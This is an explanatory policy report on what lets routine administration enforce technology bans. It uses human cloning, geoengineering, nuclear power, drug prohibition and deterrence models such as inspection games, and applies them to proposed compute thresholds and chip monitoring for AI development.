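# What makes a technology ban enforceable by routine administration: human cloning, other prohibited technologies and AI development

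## What it means to enforce a technology ban by administration

A technology ban is a rule, usually in a statute or a treaty, that forbids people to research, make, own or use some technology. Governments have banned chemical weapons, refrigerant gases that destroy the ozone layer, many drugs and human cloning. Some bans take far more force to maintain than others, and bans on human cloning are among those that take the least.

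The procedure for cloning a human is publicly known. A laboratory would take the DNA of a body cell, most probably a skin cell, put it into a donor egg whose nucleus has been removed, grow the egg into an embryo and implant the embryo in a woman's womb, as Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* explains. This has worked in mammals since researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. The Texas company Viagen now sells cloned dogs and cats for about $50,000 and horses for $85,000, and has cloned thousands of animals from more than 15 species, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas Decacorn Colossal Buys Viagen, a Texas Pioneer in Animal Cloning*. Monkeys have also been cloned, and Discover printed a photograph of two infants, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. But nobody has produced a verified human clone. Clonaid, a company tied to the Raëlian religious movement, had claimed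 14 by 2004 but let no outsider test the babies. Few people believe the claim, writes Henry Greely, a Stanford specialist in law and the biosciences, in STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020). Refractor's *30 years since Dolly the sheep* still reported no human clone in July 2026.

No country became a police state to prevent human cloning, though around 2000 many people thought no country could prevent it. In 2001 the president of an animal-cloning firm told WIRED magazine that somebody had probably cloned a human already. The writer Dave Karpf, who reread WIRED's coverage in 2024, gives a mundane explanation for why no rogue laboratory appeared. President Clinton had cut off federal money for the work. A university scientist who went ahead anyway would have had to lie to the institutional review board (the committee that must approve research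 on people) and falsify the annual paperwork. The university would have dismissed the whole team, and its junior members would have been unemployable. Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, so the team would have had to keep up the fraud through many failures.

### Administration and the heavier means

Karpf's brakes are examples of administrative enforcement. The term covers licences, registration, inspection, reporting duties, funding conditions, fines and the withdrawal of permits, with criminal prosecution as a last resort. An agency that works this way has a list of the people it regulates, because they had to apply to it for permission. Most of its information comes from their applications and reports, and inspectors check a sample of it. The main sanction is the loss of a permit, a grant or a career, so it works only against people who have one to lose.

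Criminal police start without the list, so detectives have to identify offenders through informers, searches and arrests, and courts punish them afterwards. Intelligence services go further, intercepting messages, recruiting agents or studying satellite images to find people who are hiding and whom nobody has yet accused of anything. If the violator is a government, or is protected by one, the remaining option is for other states to coerce that government through sanctions, threats or force.

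Real bans mix administration with criminal prosecution. Licensing statutes nearly always include a prison term, and one could argue that the prison term is why licence holders cooperate. The useful test is where the state's daily effort goes. If a small inspectorate does nearly all the work and prosecutors rarely open a case, the ban is enforced by administration. In the rest of this report, a technology is governable if a state can keep violations of the ban to a tolerable number without taking on a greater burden than it is willing to bear.

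### Research, making, possession and use

An agency has to monitor different things depending on what the law forbids. For a ban on research, it monitors grant applications, papers and experiments. For a ban on making something, it monitors sites, equipment and materials. A ban on possession is harder to enforce because an object can stay hidden for years, and finding it takes inventories or searches. For a ban on use, the agency has to look for effects, customers or victims.

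An early ban can make later ones unnecessary. Geoengineering, in the form most people discuss, means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's study for the research group AI Impacts, describes resistance to publishing papers, running outdoor experiments and deploying the technology. According to the study, successful resistance at each stage blocked all the later ones.

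The same division applies to artificial intelligence. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and for the largest models it uses many thousands of specialised chips. It produces the model weights, a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running the finished model is called inference. Compute is the quantity of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product. A compute threshold is a legal limit on the FLOP that a developer may use to train one model.

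*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban research on training methods that greatly raise a general-purpose model's abilities or greatly cut the compute needed, on ways to spread training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on narrow applications, such as medicine, would remain unrestricted. The drafters suggest that states might contain the restricted research through existing regulatory frameworks, which assumes that routine administration can enforce the ban.

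*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would mainly restrict the making of dangerous AI models. It would combine a compute threshold with a rule that every cluster of AI chips above a certain size must move into a monitored data centre, and officials would track new chips from the factory to ensure they go only there. Inference on today's models would remain legal, because the paper does not class them as catastrophically dangerous. Once somebody had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inference could no longer go unrestricted. Monitors would have to recognise forbidden workloads or verify that chips run only approved models, and they would also have to watch small clusters capable of running the dangerous model. The difficulty of policing use therefore depends on how well the ban on making such models has held. Possession of the weights would be harder to police, because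 a file is much easier to copy and hide than a building full of chips.

Those chips have both permitted and forbidden uses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours building the capacity for a global halt, concedes that this dual use may require closer monitoring than other technologies have needed.

### What could account for the difference

Three groups of factors might explain why inspectors are enough to enforce some bans but not others. The first is the money, prestige or power that a violator expects to gain by breaking the ban undetected. The second is the burden that enforcement places on the agency's budget and on people who obey the ban. The third is technical and includes whether production runs through a few suppliers or sites, whether an inspector can tell forbidden work from permitted work, and how many violations can succeed without defeating the ban's purpose.

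That last number differs between technologies. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, observes that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a success rate that would be excellent for a ban on reactors would be too low for a ban on AI.

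### Surveys of technologies that nobody built

The widest search for precedents is by Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His longer list held about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he warned that many needed much more analysis. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Some of the other cases had nothing to do with danger. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear bomb, and in the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

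Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict. Three features seem to have helped actors hold back voluntarily: a long development period without profitable intermediate products, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds all three weaker or absent in AI, so he is cautious about applying his conclusion there.

AI Impacts studied fewer cases in more depth. It looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which an actor could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Geoengineering is the largest case by value. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A taboo kept the literature to one or two papers a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist who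 edited a climate journal, broke it. By 2009 the count had passed 50. As of 2023 there had still been no outdoor experiments, though researchers had attempted two since 2010. Law played almost no part in this restraint. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, funders listened to them, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal.

Nuclear power comes closer to administrative enforcement. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares four countries. France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy's voters turned against them in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided on a phase-out after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Closing half its plants added about $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs and caused some 1,100 early deaths a year from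 air pollution. The United States never banned reactors, but its Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and construction of new plants all but stopped. A licensing office thus came close to ending a technology that the law permitted, though Heninger cannot say whether anybody intended it. Despite Italy's earlier outright prohibition, its government was drawing up plans by August 2025 to return to nuclear power, as Martuscelli reported in *Giorgia Meloni's government bets on unproven nuclear tech* (2025).

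The third study concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by two months, which would have been worth $0.8–1.8 trillion to the United States alone. One trial eventually ran, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger traces the delay to the incentives of review boards. A board becomes notorious if it approves a scandalous study but gets little credit for approving a great discovery, and nobody can appeal its decisions. Review boards don't ban challenge trials, and have approved them for dozens of diseases, but they do slow them down. A reader commenting on the forum copy of Korzekwa's post, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, points out that a board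 applies human judgement to each case, so nobody has to specify exactly what is forbidden. That might be useful in banning a technology that is hard to define, though the board's members would have to know what to look for.

### Why a missing technology is weak evidence for a ban

These surveys show that restraint is possible, but they are much worse at showing what produces it, because they select cases of restraint. According to its page, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searches for cases that might represent resisted temptations and then picks a promising one. If scientists disapproved of nine technologies that nobody built, we still could not judge the effect of their disapproval without knowing how many other technologies people built despite it. The nuclear study partly avoids this problem by comparing Italy with France, which went ahead.

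Selection can also work in the other direction. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember failed arms control better than weapons that nobody built. He may well be right, but this doesn't explain what caused the restraint, and some of his causal claims are shaky. For example, he attributes the decline of the early electric car to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, though poor batteries seem to explain much of it.

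If nobody wanted a technology, its absence can look just like the result of a successful ban. Korzekwa thinks this is the biggest reason to doubt the AI Impacts cases, because society would have gained from the technologies but it is often unclear that any particular actor could have profited. For example, Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more by finishing their vaccines two months early, but Korzekwa doubts it because demand for vaccines was not changing that fast.

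The same doubt applies to human cloning. Many countries have never banned it, as Greely notes, so statutes cannot fully explain the absence of clones. "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it," the stem cell scientist Robin Lovell-Badge says in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*. Refractor's explainer identifies safety as the main barrier, given how often animal cloning still fails. Funding rules and review boards may have helped prevent cloning where no statute existed, but demand was already weak.

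Demand for AI is strong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mainly cautions against relying on precedents because the technologies that states gave up often promised modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before its development would have to stop. Even nuclear power may be a poor guide. A comment under the forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and likely break even a few years later. On this argument, the gains from AI are far easier to realise than those from a reactor, and political support for strict rules is harder to win.

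## When obeying a ban pays better than breaking it

Weak demand can keep a technology from appearing even without enforcement. If somebody wants what the ban forbids, the agency has to make obeying the ban more attractive than breaking it. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, gave economists their standard model of what this requires. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but different potential gains and losses.

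### How likely detection has to be

Let G be the gain from violation, S the penalty and p the detection probability. The penalty includes everything the violator would lose on top of the gain, such as a fine, a licence, a career or years of freedom, and Becker converts each of these into money. Suppose the agency also takes away the gain whenever it catches somebody. A violator then wins G with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p, so the average result of breaking the ban is

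(1 − p)G − pS.

Obeying brings in nothing and costs nothing. It is the better choice when this expression is negative, which happens when

p > G/(G + S).

In Becker's own formula, offenders keep the gain even after conviction, so the threshold probability of conviction is G/S, the gain divided by the penalty, at least for a violator who cares only about the average result. A survey on FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the version in which a conviction wipes out the gain. The two thresholds are close only when the penalty is many times the gain.

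In an invented example, a fertility clinic could earn 2 million from a forbidden procedure. If the agency caught it, the clinic would pay a fine of 0.5 million and lose a licence worth 20 million in future earnings, so S is 20.5 million. The threshold is 2/22.5, or just under 0.09. The agency visits 25 of the 100 clinics on its list each year, chosen at random, and a visit exposes a violation 60% of the time. The detection probability is therefore 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, well above the threshold. A clinic that broke the ban would lose about 1.4 million on average.

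If the procedure needed only a workshop, and 10,000 workshops could carry it out, the same 25 visits would give a detection probability of 0.0015. To restore the probability to 0.09, the agency would have to make about 1,500 visits a year. Even that would be enough only if a workshop had as much to lose as a clinic, and an unlicensed workshop has less. If the fine of 0.5 million is the whole penalty, the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8. The agency couldn't reach that even by visiting every workshop every year, because its inspectors miss 40% of violations. It would need another way to detect them, such as a gatekeeper who reports suspicious orders.

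For a large firm, the fine may be small compared with the gain from breaking the ban. A firm that would gain 10 billion and faces a fine of 1.5 billion obeys only if the probability of detection, p, is above 0.87, which is more than most inspectorates could hope to achieve. If the firm keeps the gain when caught, no detection probability is high enough, because it would still be 8.5 billion ahead after paying the fine. A developer of advanced AI might be in this position, and ordinary companies sometimes seem to be. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson, 2026) finds abundant evidence that law enforcement often fails to deter corporations from breaking the law and doing serious harm.

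Whether the violator keeps the gain depends partly on what the gain is. A court can confiscate money, but it can't take away the fame of having been first or make other laboratories forget a published method. If the violator wants fame, or wants the knowledge to spread, detection prevents the gain only if it comes before the work is finished.

### Why not just raise the penalty?

The condition seems to offer governments a way to save money. Inspectors are expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy is to let p fall towards zero and raise the penalty to compensate. He also recognised that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is so high.

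A more basic limit on fines is that people can't pay more than they have. With p at 0.0015, the fine for a workshop would have to exceed 1.3 billion, and no workshop owns that much. Prison avoids this limit, but it costs the public money as well as hurting the prisoner. Withdrawing a clinic's licence is cheaper, but the public loses any lawful services the clinic provided.

Punishing violators rarely but severely also leaves most of them free. Anyone who breaks the ban because they misjudge the odds of punishment, or don't care about them, will probably get away with it. That may be acceptable for tax evasion, but it is a poor way to enforce a technology ban that fails after more than a few violations.

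Experienced judges tend to think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker cites work by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven serious crimes that largely supports this view. American states with higher conviction rates and heavier punishments had fewer offences, and the conviction rate usually had the larger effect. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In Becker's model, this pattern implies that offenders like taking risks, since people who dislike risk would respond more to a heavier penalty than to a higher conviction rate. The pattern gives an agency some reason to spend money on inspectors before asking the legislature for longer sentences.

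### When inspectors and violators respond to each other

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, like the chance of rain, whatever people do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Police and inspectors would rather save the effort when everybody obeys and inspect when many people don't, and the people they inspect know it. Game theorists call this contest an inspection game.

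Neither the agency nor the clinics can settle on one course of action. If the agency always inspects, every clinic obeys and the inspections are wasted. If it stops, clinics start to violate the ban and it should inspect again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agency inspects and the clinics violate at random, each with a fixed probability. Each side's probability must make the other side's two options equally good, because a side that preferred one option would always choose it.

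The clinics are indifferent when p equals G/(G + S). In the example this takes about 15 visits a year to 100 clinics. For the agency, let a visit cost k, let a violation do harm h unless an inspector stops it, and let d be the chance that a visit exposes a violation. If a share v of the clinics is violating, an average visit prevents harm worth v × d × h. The agency is indifferent when this equals the cost of the visit, so

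v = k/(dh).

If a visit costs 30,000, a violation does a million in harm and d is still 60%, the violation rate is 30,000/600,000, or 5%.

The formula includes neither the gain nor the penalty. If the legislature doubles S to 41 million, 5% of clinics still violate in the new equilibrium, and the agency cuts its visits from about 15 to 8. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may well reduce offences at first, but the police then notice that they have less to do and relax, and offences return to their earlier level. He finds the same for policies that reward people for obeying the law. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the same pattern from slightly different payoffs, using the inspector's reward for a detection instead of the harm.

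Cheaper or more reliable inspections do lower the violation rate. Greater harm per violation also lowers it, because an agency with more at stake will inspect on a smaller suspicion. If each violation did 100 million in harm, the rate would fall to 0.05%, or about one violation every 20 years among 100 clinics. Hidden workshops raise the rate, because finding them adds to the cost of each visit. Once a visit costs more than the harm it could prevent (600,000 in the original example), the agency never inspects and everybody violates the ban.

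Real offenders and police may not follow each other's habits as closely as Tsebelis's game assumes. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game with findings from studies mainly in the United Kingdom, and concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending after all, though less reliably than crime prevention does. Tsebelis's result also assumes that the agency has not committed in advance to how often it will inspect, but agencies can sometimes make that commitment.

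Suppose the agency announces that it will visit 15 randomly chosen clinics a year, whatever it finds. The detection probability is then 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, just above the threshold, so every clinic does better by obeying. The number of visits is the same as before, but the violation rate drops from 5% to zero. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves a version of this for a series of inspections. The inspector commits to the random schedule he would have used anyway, and the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. An earlier draft, *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), credits the observation to the mathematician Michael Maschler and shows, for a simple two-player game, that the inspector is better off committing. A higher penalty also becomes useful again, because if S doubles, the agency can announce 8 visits instead of 15 and still deter everyone.

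The announcement has to be believable, which is difficult because when every clinic obeys, the inspectors find nothing year after year, and a finance ministry may ask why it is paying them. Fixing the number of visits by statute, or funding the inspectorate from licence fees, would make the promise harder to break. Routine administrators can probably keep such a promise more easily than criminal police, who have to move officers to wherever the latest crimes are. States have wanted the same kind of promise from each other. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the arms control and disarmament problems of the 1960s, and describes the idea of an inspector who announces a strategy and keeps to it as a natural fit there.

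### Acting before the harm

Inspection games assume that the state punishes the forbidden act. It could also wait to see whether the act does any harm, or try to make the act impossible. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, compares methods of enforcement by when the state intervenes, what kind of sanction it uses and who initiates enforcement. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, restates the theory with examples. A town can fence off a reservoir to keep polluters out. An inspector can fine a hotel that has no sprinklers, even if it never has a fire. The victim of a car accident can sue the driver.

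Waiting for harm before punishing anyone has two advantages. The courts have far fewer cases to hear, because most dangerous acts cause no harm. Shavell guesses that punishing every careless act that might injure someone would multiply the number of cases by at least a thousand. Waiting also lets officials learn from accidents which acts are dangerous, which helps if they know less about this than the people they regulate.

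But a penalty may not deter someone who can't pay it. In Shavell's example, an act earns a person 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state acts only after harm, it has to threaten a loss of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A person with assets of 300 would go ahead. If the state instead penalizes the act itself every time, charging the average harm of 100, it deters anybody who has at least 50 to lose. The gap between the assets needed for deterrence under the two approaches widens as the harm becomes less likely and larger.

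Shavell thinks this is why governments regulate nuclear reactors, drugs and fire safety in advance. An accident could do far more damage than the owner's assets would cover, and years later nobody may be able to prove what caused a particular cancer. Members of the public can't inspect a plant themselves, because they lack the expertise and wouldn't be let in. He describes much of this discussion as conjecture, but it fits the technologies that people most want to ban. A lawsuit after the event would be worth little in those cases, because the damages would be too large for anyone to pay or, at worst, no one would be left to sue.

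Acting early works only if officials can tell in advance what to forbid. Shavell observes that safety rules concentrate on precautions that are plainly worthwhile and easy to check. An inspector can see in a minute whether a hotel has sprinklers, but would have to watch for weeks to learn whether the staff use the barbecue safely. A technology ban is easier to administer if compliance is as easy to check as the sprinklers. Licensing is one way to achieve this, because applicants have to describe the work before starting and officials can refuse permission.

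### Why firms obey when fines are rare

By these calculations, many existing regulations should fail. *Regulatory dealing* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violators it finds, and that the expected penalty for a firm it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms comply much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

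In Harrington's model, the agency divides firms into two groups. It inspects firms in good standing rarely and fines them lightly, while it inspects the others often and fines them heavily. A firm caught in a violation moves into the strict group and has to comply for some time before it can return. A firm that breaks the rules therefore risks both a fine and a period of heavy enforcement.

Suppose compliance costs a firm 100 a year, and a firm in good standing that violates the rule faces a 10% chance of a fine of 200. The expected fine is 20, so violating is cheaper if the firm considers only that year. But if being caught also means time in the strict group, at a further cost of 900, the expected loss rises to 10% of 1,100, or 110, and obeying is cheaper. The agency gains this leverage without raising the ordinary fine or hiring many inspectors, because it concentrates its visits on firms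 with a bad record.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the idea in a laboratory, moving participants between two such groups according to their record. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model in which people reason imperfectly accounted for the difference. An agency that relies on leverage should therefore expect some violations even when it has calculated the incentives correctly.

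*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which enforcement looks weak because the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. This may be a sensible way to regulate a factory with dozens of pollution limits to meet, but it is little help with a ban on a single dangerous act, where the agency has no violations it can safely overlook.

Both explanations also depend on the firm expecting to deal with the agency for years, as a fertility clinic or a university does. Someone who plans to break the ban once and then disappear has no reason to stay in good standing, and neither does a developer who believes that one success would put it beyond the agency's reach.

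### Drugs and stubborn demand

The ban on illegal drugs is hard to enforce because people want them almost regardless of price. American presidents since Richard Nixon have used the police, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Central Intelligence Agency, the armed forces and a dedicated drug agency against the trade. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) points out that none of them had claimed victory by the time it was published.

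Their explanation depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. Enforcement raises dealers' costs through lost shipments, prison terms and spending on hiding, and dealers pass these costs on to their customers. If the price rises by 20% and the elasticity is −0.5, customers buy about 10% less but spend 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much as before. In a competitive trade the sellers' costs roughly equal their revenue, so 8% more resources go into producing, smuggling and concealing drugs. At this elasticity, stricter enforcement makes the illegal industry bigger in money terms even though it sells less.

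With an elasticity of −1.5, the same rise in price would cut purchases by 30% and total spending by 16%. The trade would shrink, leaving fewer dealers to catch. The government's costs depend partly on the size of the illegal trade, so a tougher policy raises them quickly when demand responds little to price, and can even lower them when demand is very elastic.

Becker and colleagues add that heavier penalties lead dealers to spend more on avoiding capture. The street price rises to cover the average dealer's risk, so dealers who escape punishment earn more than before. A ban also changes who is in the business. When the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal brewers and distillers left, and people who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. An agency that begins with a list of respectable licence holders could likewise find them replaced by people who aren't on the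 list if the trade remained profitable enough.

Nobody has reliable figures for the elasticity of demand for drugs, because illegal sellers don't publish prices and quantities. Most estimates are around one-half, though one or two are larger, and addicts may respond more to price over the long run. If one-half is right, then by the paper's calculations the drug war makes economic sense only if the harm to society is more than twice the value that users place on their drugs. The paper argues that a tax on legal drugs could reduce consumption by more than the best possible prohibition, provided that legalisation didn't make many more people want them. The authors admit that the evidence on whether it would is unclear.

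A tax is sensible when harm accumulates with each dose, but it is no use when even one violation is unacceptable. The paper advises police to concentrate on small, weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price most. That advice needs the same caution, since the strongest producer is the main concern when a technology could do great damage in one use.

A ban is easier to enforce when a legal substitute exists, because without one, sellers can count on buyers to pay for the risk of breaking the law. People who want a child can usually turn to other fertility treatments or to adoption, so a modest increase in the cost or risk of cloning would probably deter most of them.

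### Do people really calculate?

Many people obey the law without working out what they could get away with. They may think the forbidden act is wrong, or accept that the authority has a right to make the rule, which political scientists call legitimacy. If these beliefs explain most compliance, an agency that concentrates on detection and penalties is working on the less important causes of it.

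The main evidence for this view is that most firms seem to comply even though inspectors are few and penalties limited, as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note in their study of paper mills. Researchers outside economics attribute this to social norms and a corporate culture that encourages compliance. They have interviewed companies to find out how pressure from regulators and the public affects decisions.

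This evidence is real but hard to interpret. Harrington's two groups could also explain the gap, as could managers overestimating the risk of an inspection. Interviews help, but managers have an obvious reason to say they comply on principle. High compliance also doesn't show whether people respect the authority or merely dislike the banned act. The corporate lawbreaking that Admati and colleagues describe suggests that norms restrain firms much less when a lot of money is at stake.

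Norms and penalties also overlap more than the objection implies. Disapproval can be part of S, for instance when nobody will hire a scientist who took part in forbidden work. Colleagues who disapprove are more likely to report what they see, which raises p.

Becker's equation for the number of offences includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he expected education in law-abidingness to reduce crime. Becker and colleagues later argued that campaigns to discourage demand for illegal goods can be worthwhile because they save on enforcement. One can add a scruple to the deterrence condition as a cost M, which the violator bears whether or not anybody finds out. The detection probability needed to deter then falls to (G − M)/(G + S). A clinic owner who would need 1.5 million to overcome a bad conscience would be deterred by a detection probability of only about 0.02, and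 one who would need more than 2 million would be deterred without any inspection.

Scruples vary, however, and the average is a poor guide to how the least scrupulous people will act. If 99% of the 10,000 workshops would refuse the procedure on principle, 100 would still be willing to do it, and the agency would not know which ones.

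## How the bans on human cloning and embryo editing are enforced

The clinic in the previous section's example was easy to police because it had an address, a licence and years of income to lose. Real fertility clinics are in much the same position, and two forbidden procedures, human cloning and heritable embryo editing, cannot be done without them. Heritable editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit. Nobody has verifiably cloned a baby, but a Chinese scientist produced edited babies in 2018, and at least two American companies are now developing heritable editing.

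### Cloning a primate step by step

A cloning project starts with eggs. A doctor gives a woman hormones so that many eggs ripen at once, then collects them, as in ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), where a laboratory fertilises eggs outside the body. One collection usually yields 10 to 20 eggs, according to *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, Undark's report on the embryo-editing business.

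A technician working under a microscope then removes each egg's nucleus and fuses the egg with a body cell from the individual to be copied. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* describes the treatments this takes in monkeys. The team used a virus to fuse the cells and two chemicals to start the egg dividing. It then added a drug and the genetic instructions for an enzyme, which together help reset DNA that is still set up for a body cell. When the embryos had two to eight cells, the team moved them into surrogate mothers. A human project would follow the same steps, followed by a nine-month pregnancy with check-ups and a delivery.

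Fertility treatment already involves many of the techniques used in cloning, as the National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) pointed out, so a clinic would have much of the equipment and some of the skill. In 2013 a team in Oregon, a state with no law on cloning, completed the laboratory half of the process by making cloned human embryos, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report that favours a complete ban. The team wanted to obtain stem cells, and research of this kind stops well before a pregnancy, in many countries because of a 14-day limit on growing embryos. It would become an attempt to produce a baby if an embryo were transferred to a womb.

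Most of the failures come after that step. In 2018 a Shanghai team announced the birth of the first monkeys cloned from body cells, the long-tailed macaques Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. Scientific American's *Meet ReTro, the First Cloned Rhesus Monkey to Reach Adulthood* reports that the team made 109 cloned embryos and implanted nearly three-quarters of them. Those embryos came from the cells of a foetus. When the researchers used cells from adult monkeys, more surrogates became pregnant but both infants soon died, which suggested that copying an adult would be difficult. The gene-edited macaque was a living animal, and cloning it took 325 embryos and 65 surrogates, of whom 16 became pregnant. About 1.5% of the embryos led to a live birth.

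Rhesus monkeys were harder to clone. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 484 cloned embryos with 499 made by injecting sperm into eggs. The cloned embryos implanted in the womb half as often. Among failed pregnancies in both monkey species, half of the cloned ones had ended by about day 60, and half of the others by about day 130. The cloned embryos had lost chemical marks that normally silence one parent's copy of certain genes, and their placentas grew abnormally. To address this, the team put the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, inside the outer shell of a fertilised embryo, which becomes the placenta. One monkey born this way had lived for more than two years when the team wrote its paper.

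| Experiment | Surrogates | Pregnant | Live births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, foetal cells (2018) | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, adult cells (2018) | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method (2024) | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkeys, replacement placenta (2024) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

One survivor is too few to establish a success rate for the new method, which also needs a second embryo for every clone. Scientists have cloned 25 species of mammal, but Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, puts the yield at only 0.1% to 5% of the eggs used.

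These numbers matter for enforcement because they determine how many people would know about a human cloning project. At 10 to 20 eggs per collection, 484 embryos would take at least 25 donors even if every egg produced an embryo. American clinics typically pay about $5,000 a cycle for eggs, according to The New Atlantis, so the eggs would cost about $125,000, which one rich client could afford. Keeping the project secret would be harder, because the donors and 96 surrogates would total at least 121 women. If each had an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98¹²¹, or about 91%. Humans may be easier to clone than rhesus monkeys, but nobody could know that before trying.

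### A licence in Britain, a letter in America

Britain has the most complete system. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Parliament created in 1990, licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, both public and private. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the 1990 statute did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Within weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation.

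A 2008 statute replaced that Act with a broader rule. Clinics may now transfer only "permitted" embryos, which come from an egg and a sperm whose DNA nobody has altered, with an exception for preventing some inherited diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The rule covers both cloning and editing, and the HFEA doesn't have to list forbidden techniques because transferring any other embryo is illegal. Laws that name a technique are easier to get around. California's early ban covered the transfer of a human nucleus into a human egg, and the National Research Council observed that it would not have applied to someone who used a cow's egg.

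The United States has no federal statute against cloning a person. Congress considered many bills after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, with proposed fines from $5,000 to $1 million. The House voted 265 to 162 for a criminal ban in 2001, but the Senate never voted on it. Almost nobody in Congress defended cloning to produce children, but one side wanted to ban cloning embryos for research too, and the other wanted to protect it. The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning, ten that banned only cloning to produce children, and more than half that had no law on the subject.

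In the absence of a statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over human cloning. In 1998 it wrote to institutional review boards that anyone wishing to use cloning to create a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The agency has no power over the practice of medicine, but it regulates drugs and biological products. It argued that a cloned egg cell was such a product because the laboratory had altered the cell's biological characteristics.

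Some lawyers doubted that a court would uphold the FDA's claim of authority over human cloning, since pregnancy is not a disease and a cloned embryo doesn't treat anything. The National Research Council quotes Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, on the claim's practical effect: "if FDA says it has authority, it does have authority until somebody challenges it". No clinic has obtained a ruling against the claim. To seek one, a clinic would have had to announce that it wanted to clone people and then pay for the lawsuit.

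The other American controls had large gaps. Most fertility clinics received no federal money, so the government couldn't threaten to withdraw it. A private doctor could also avoid a review board by describing the work as "innovative therapy" instead of research. Charo suggested making clinics strictly liable, so they would have to pay for failures even if nobody proved negligence. With failure rates like those in the table, that liability would have frightened most clinics and their insurers.

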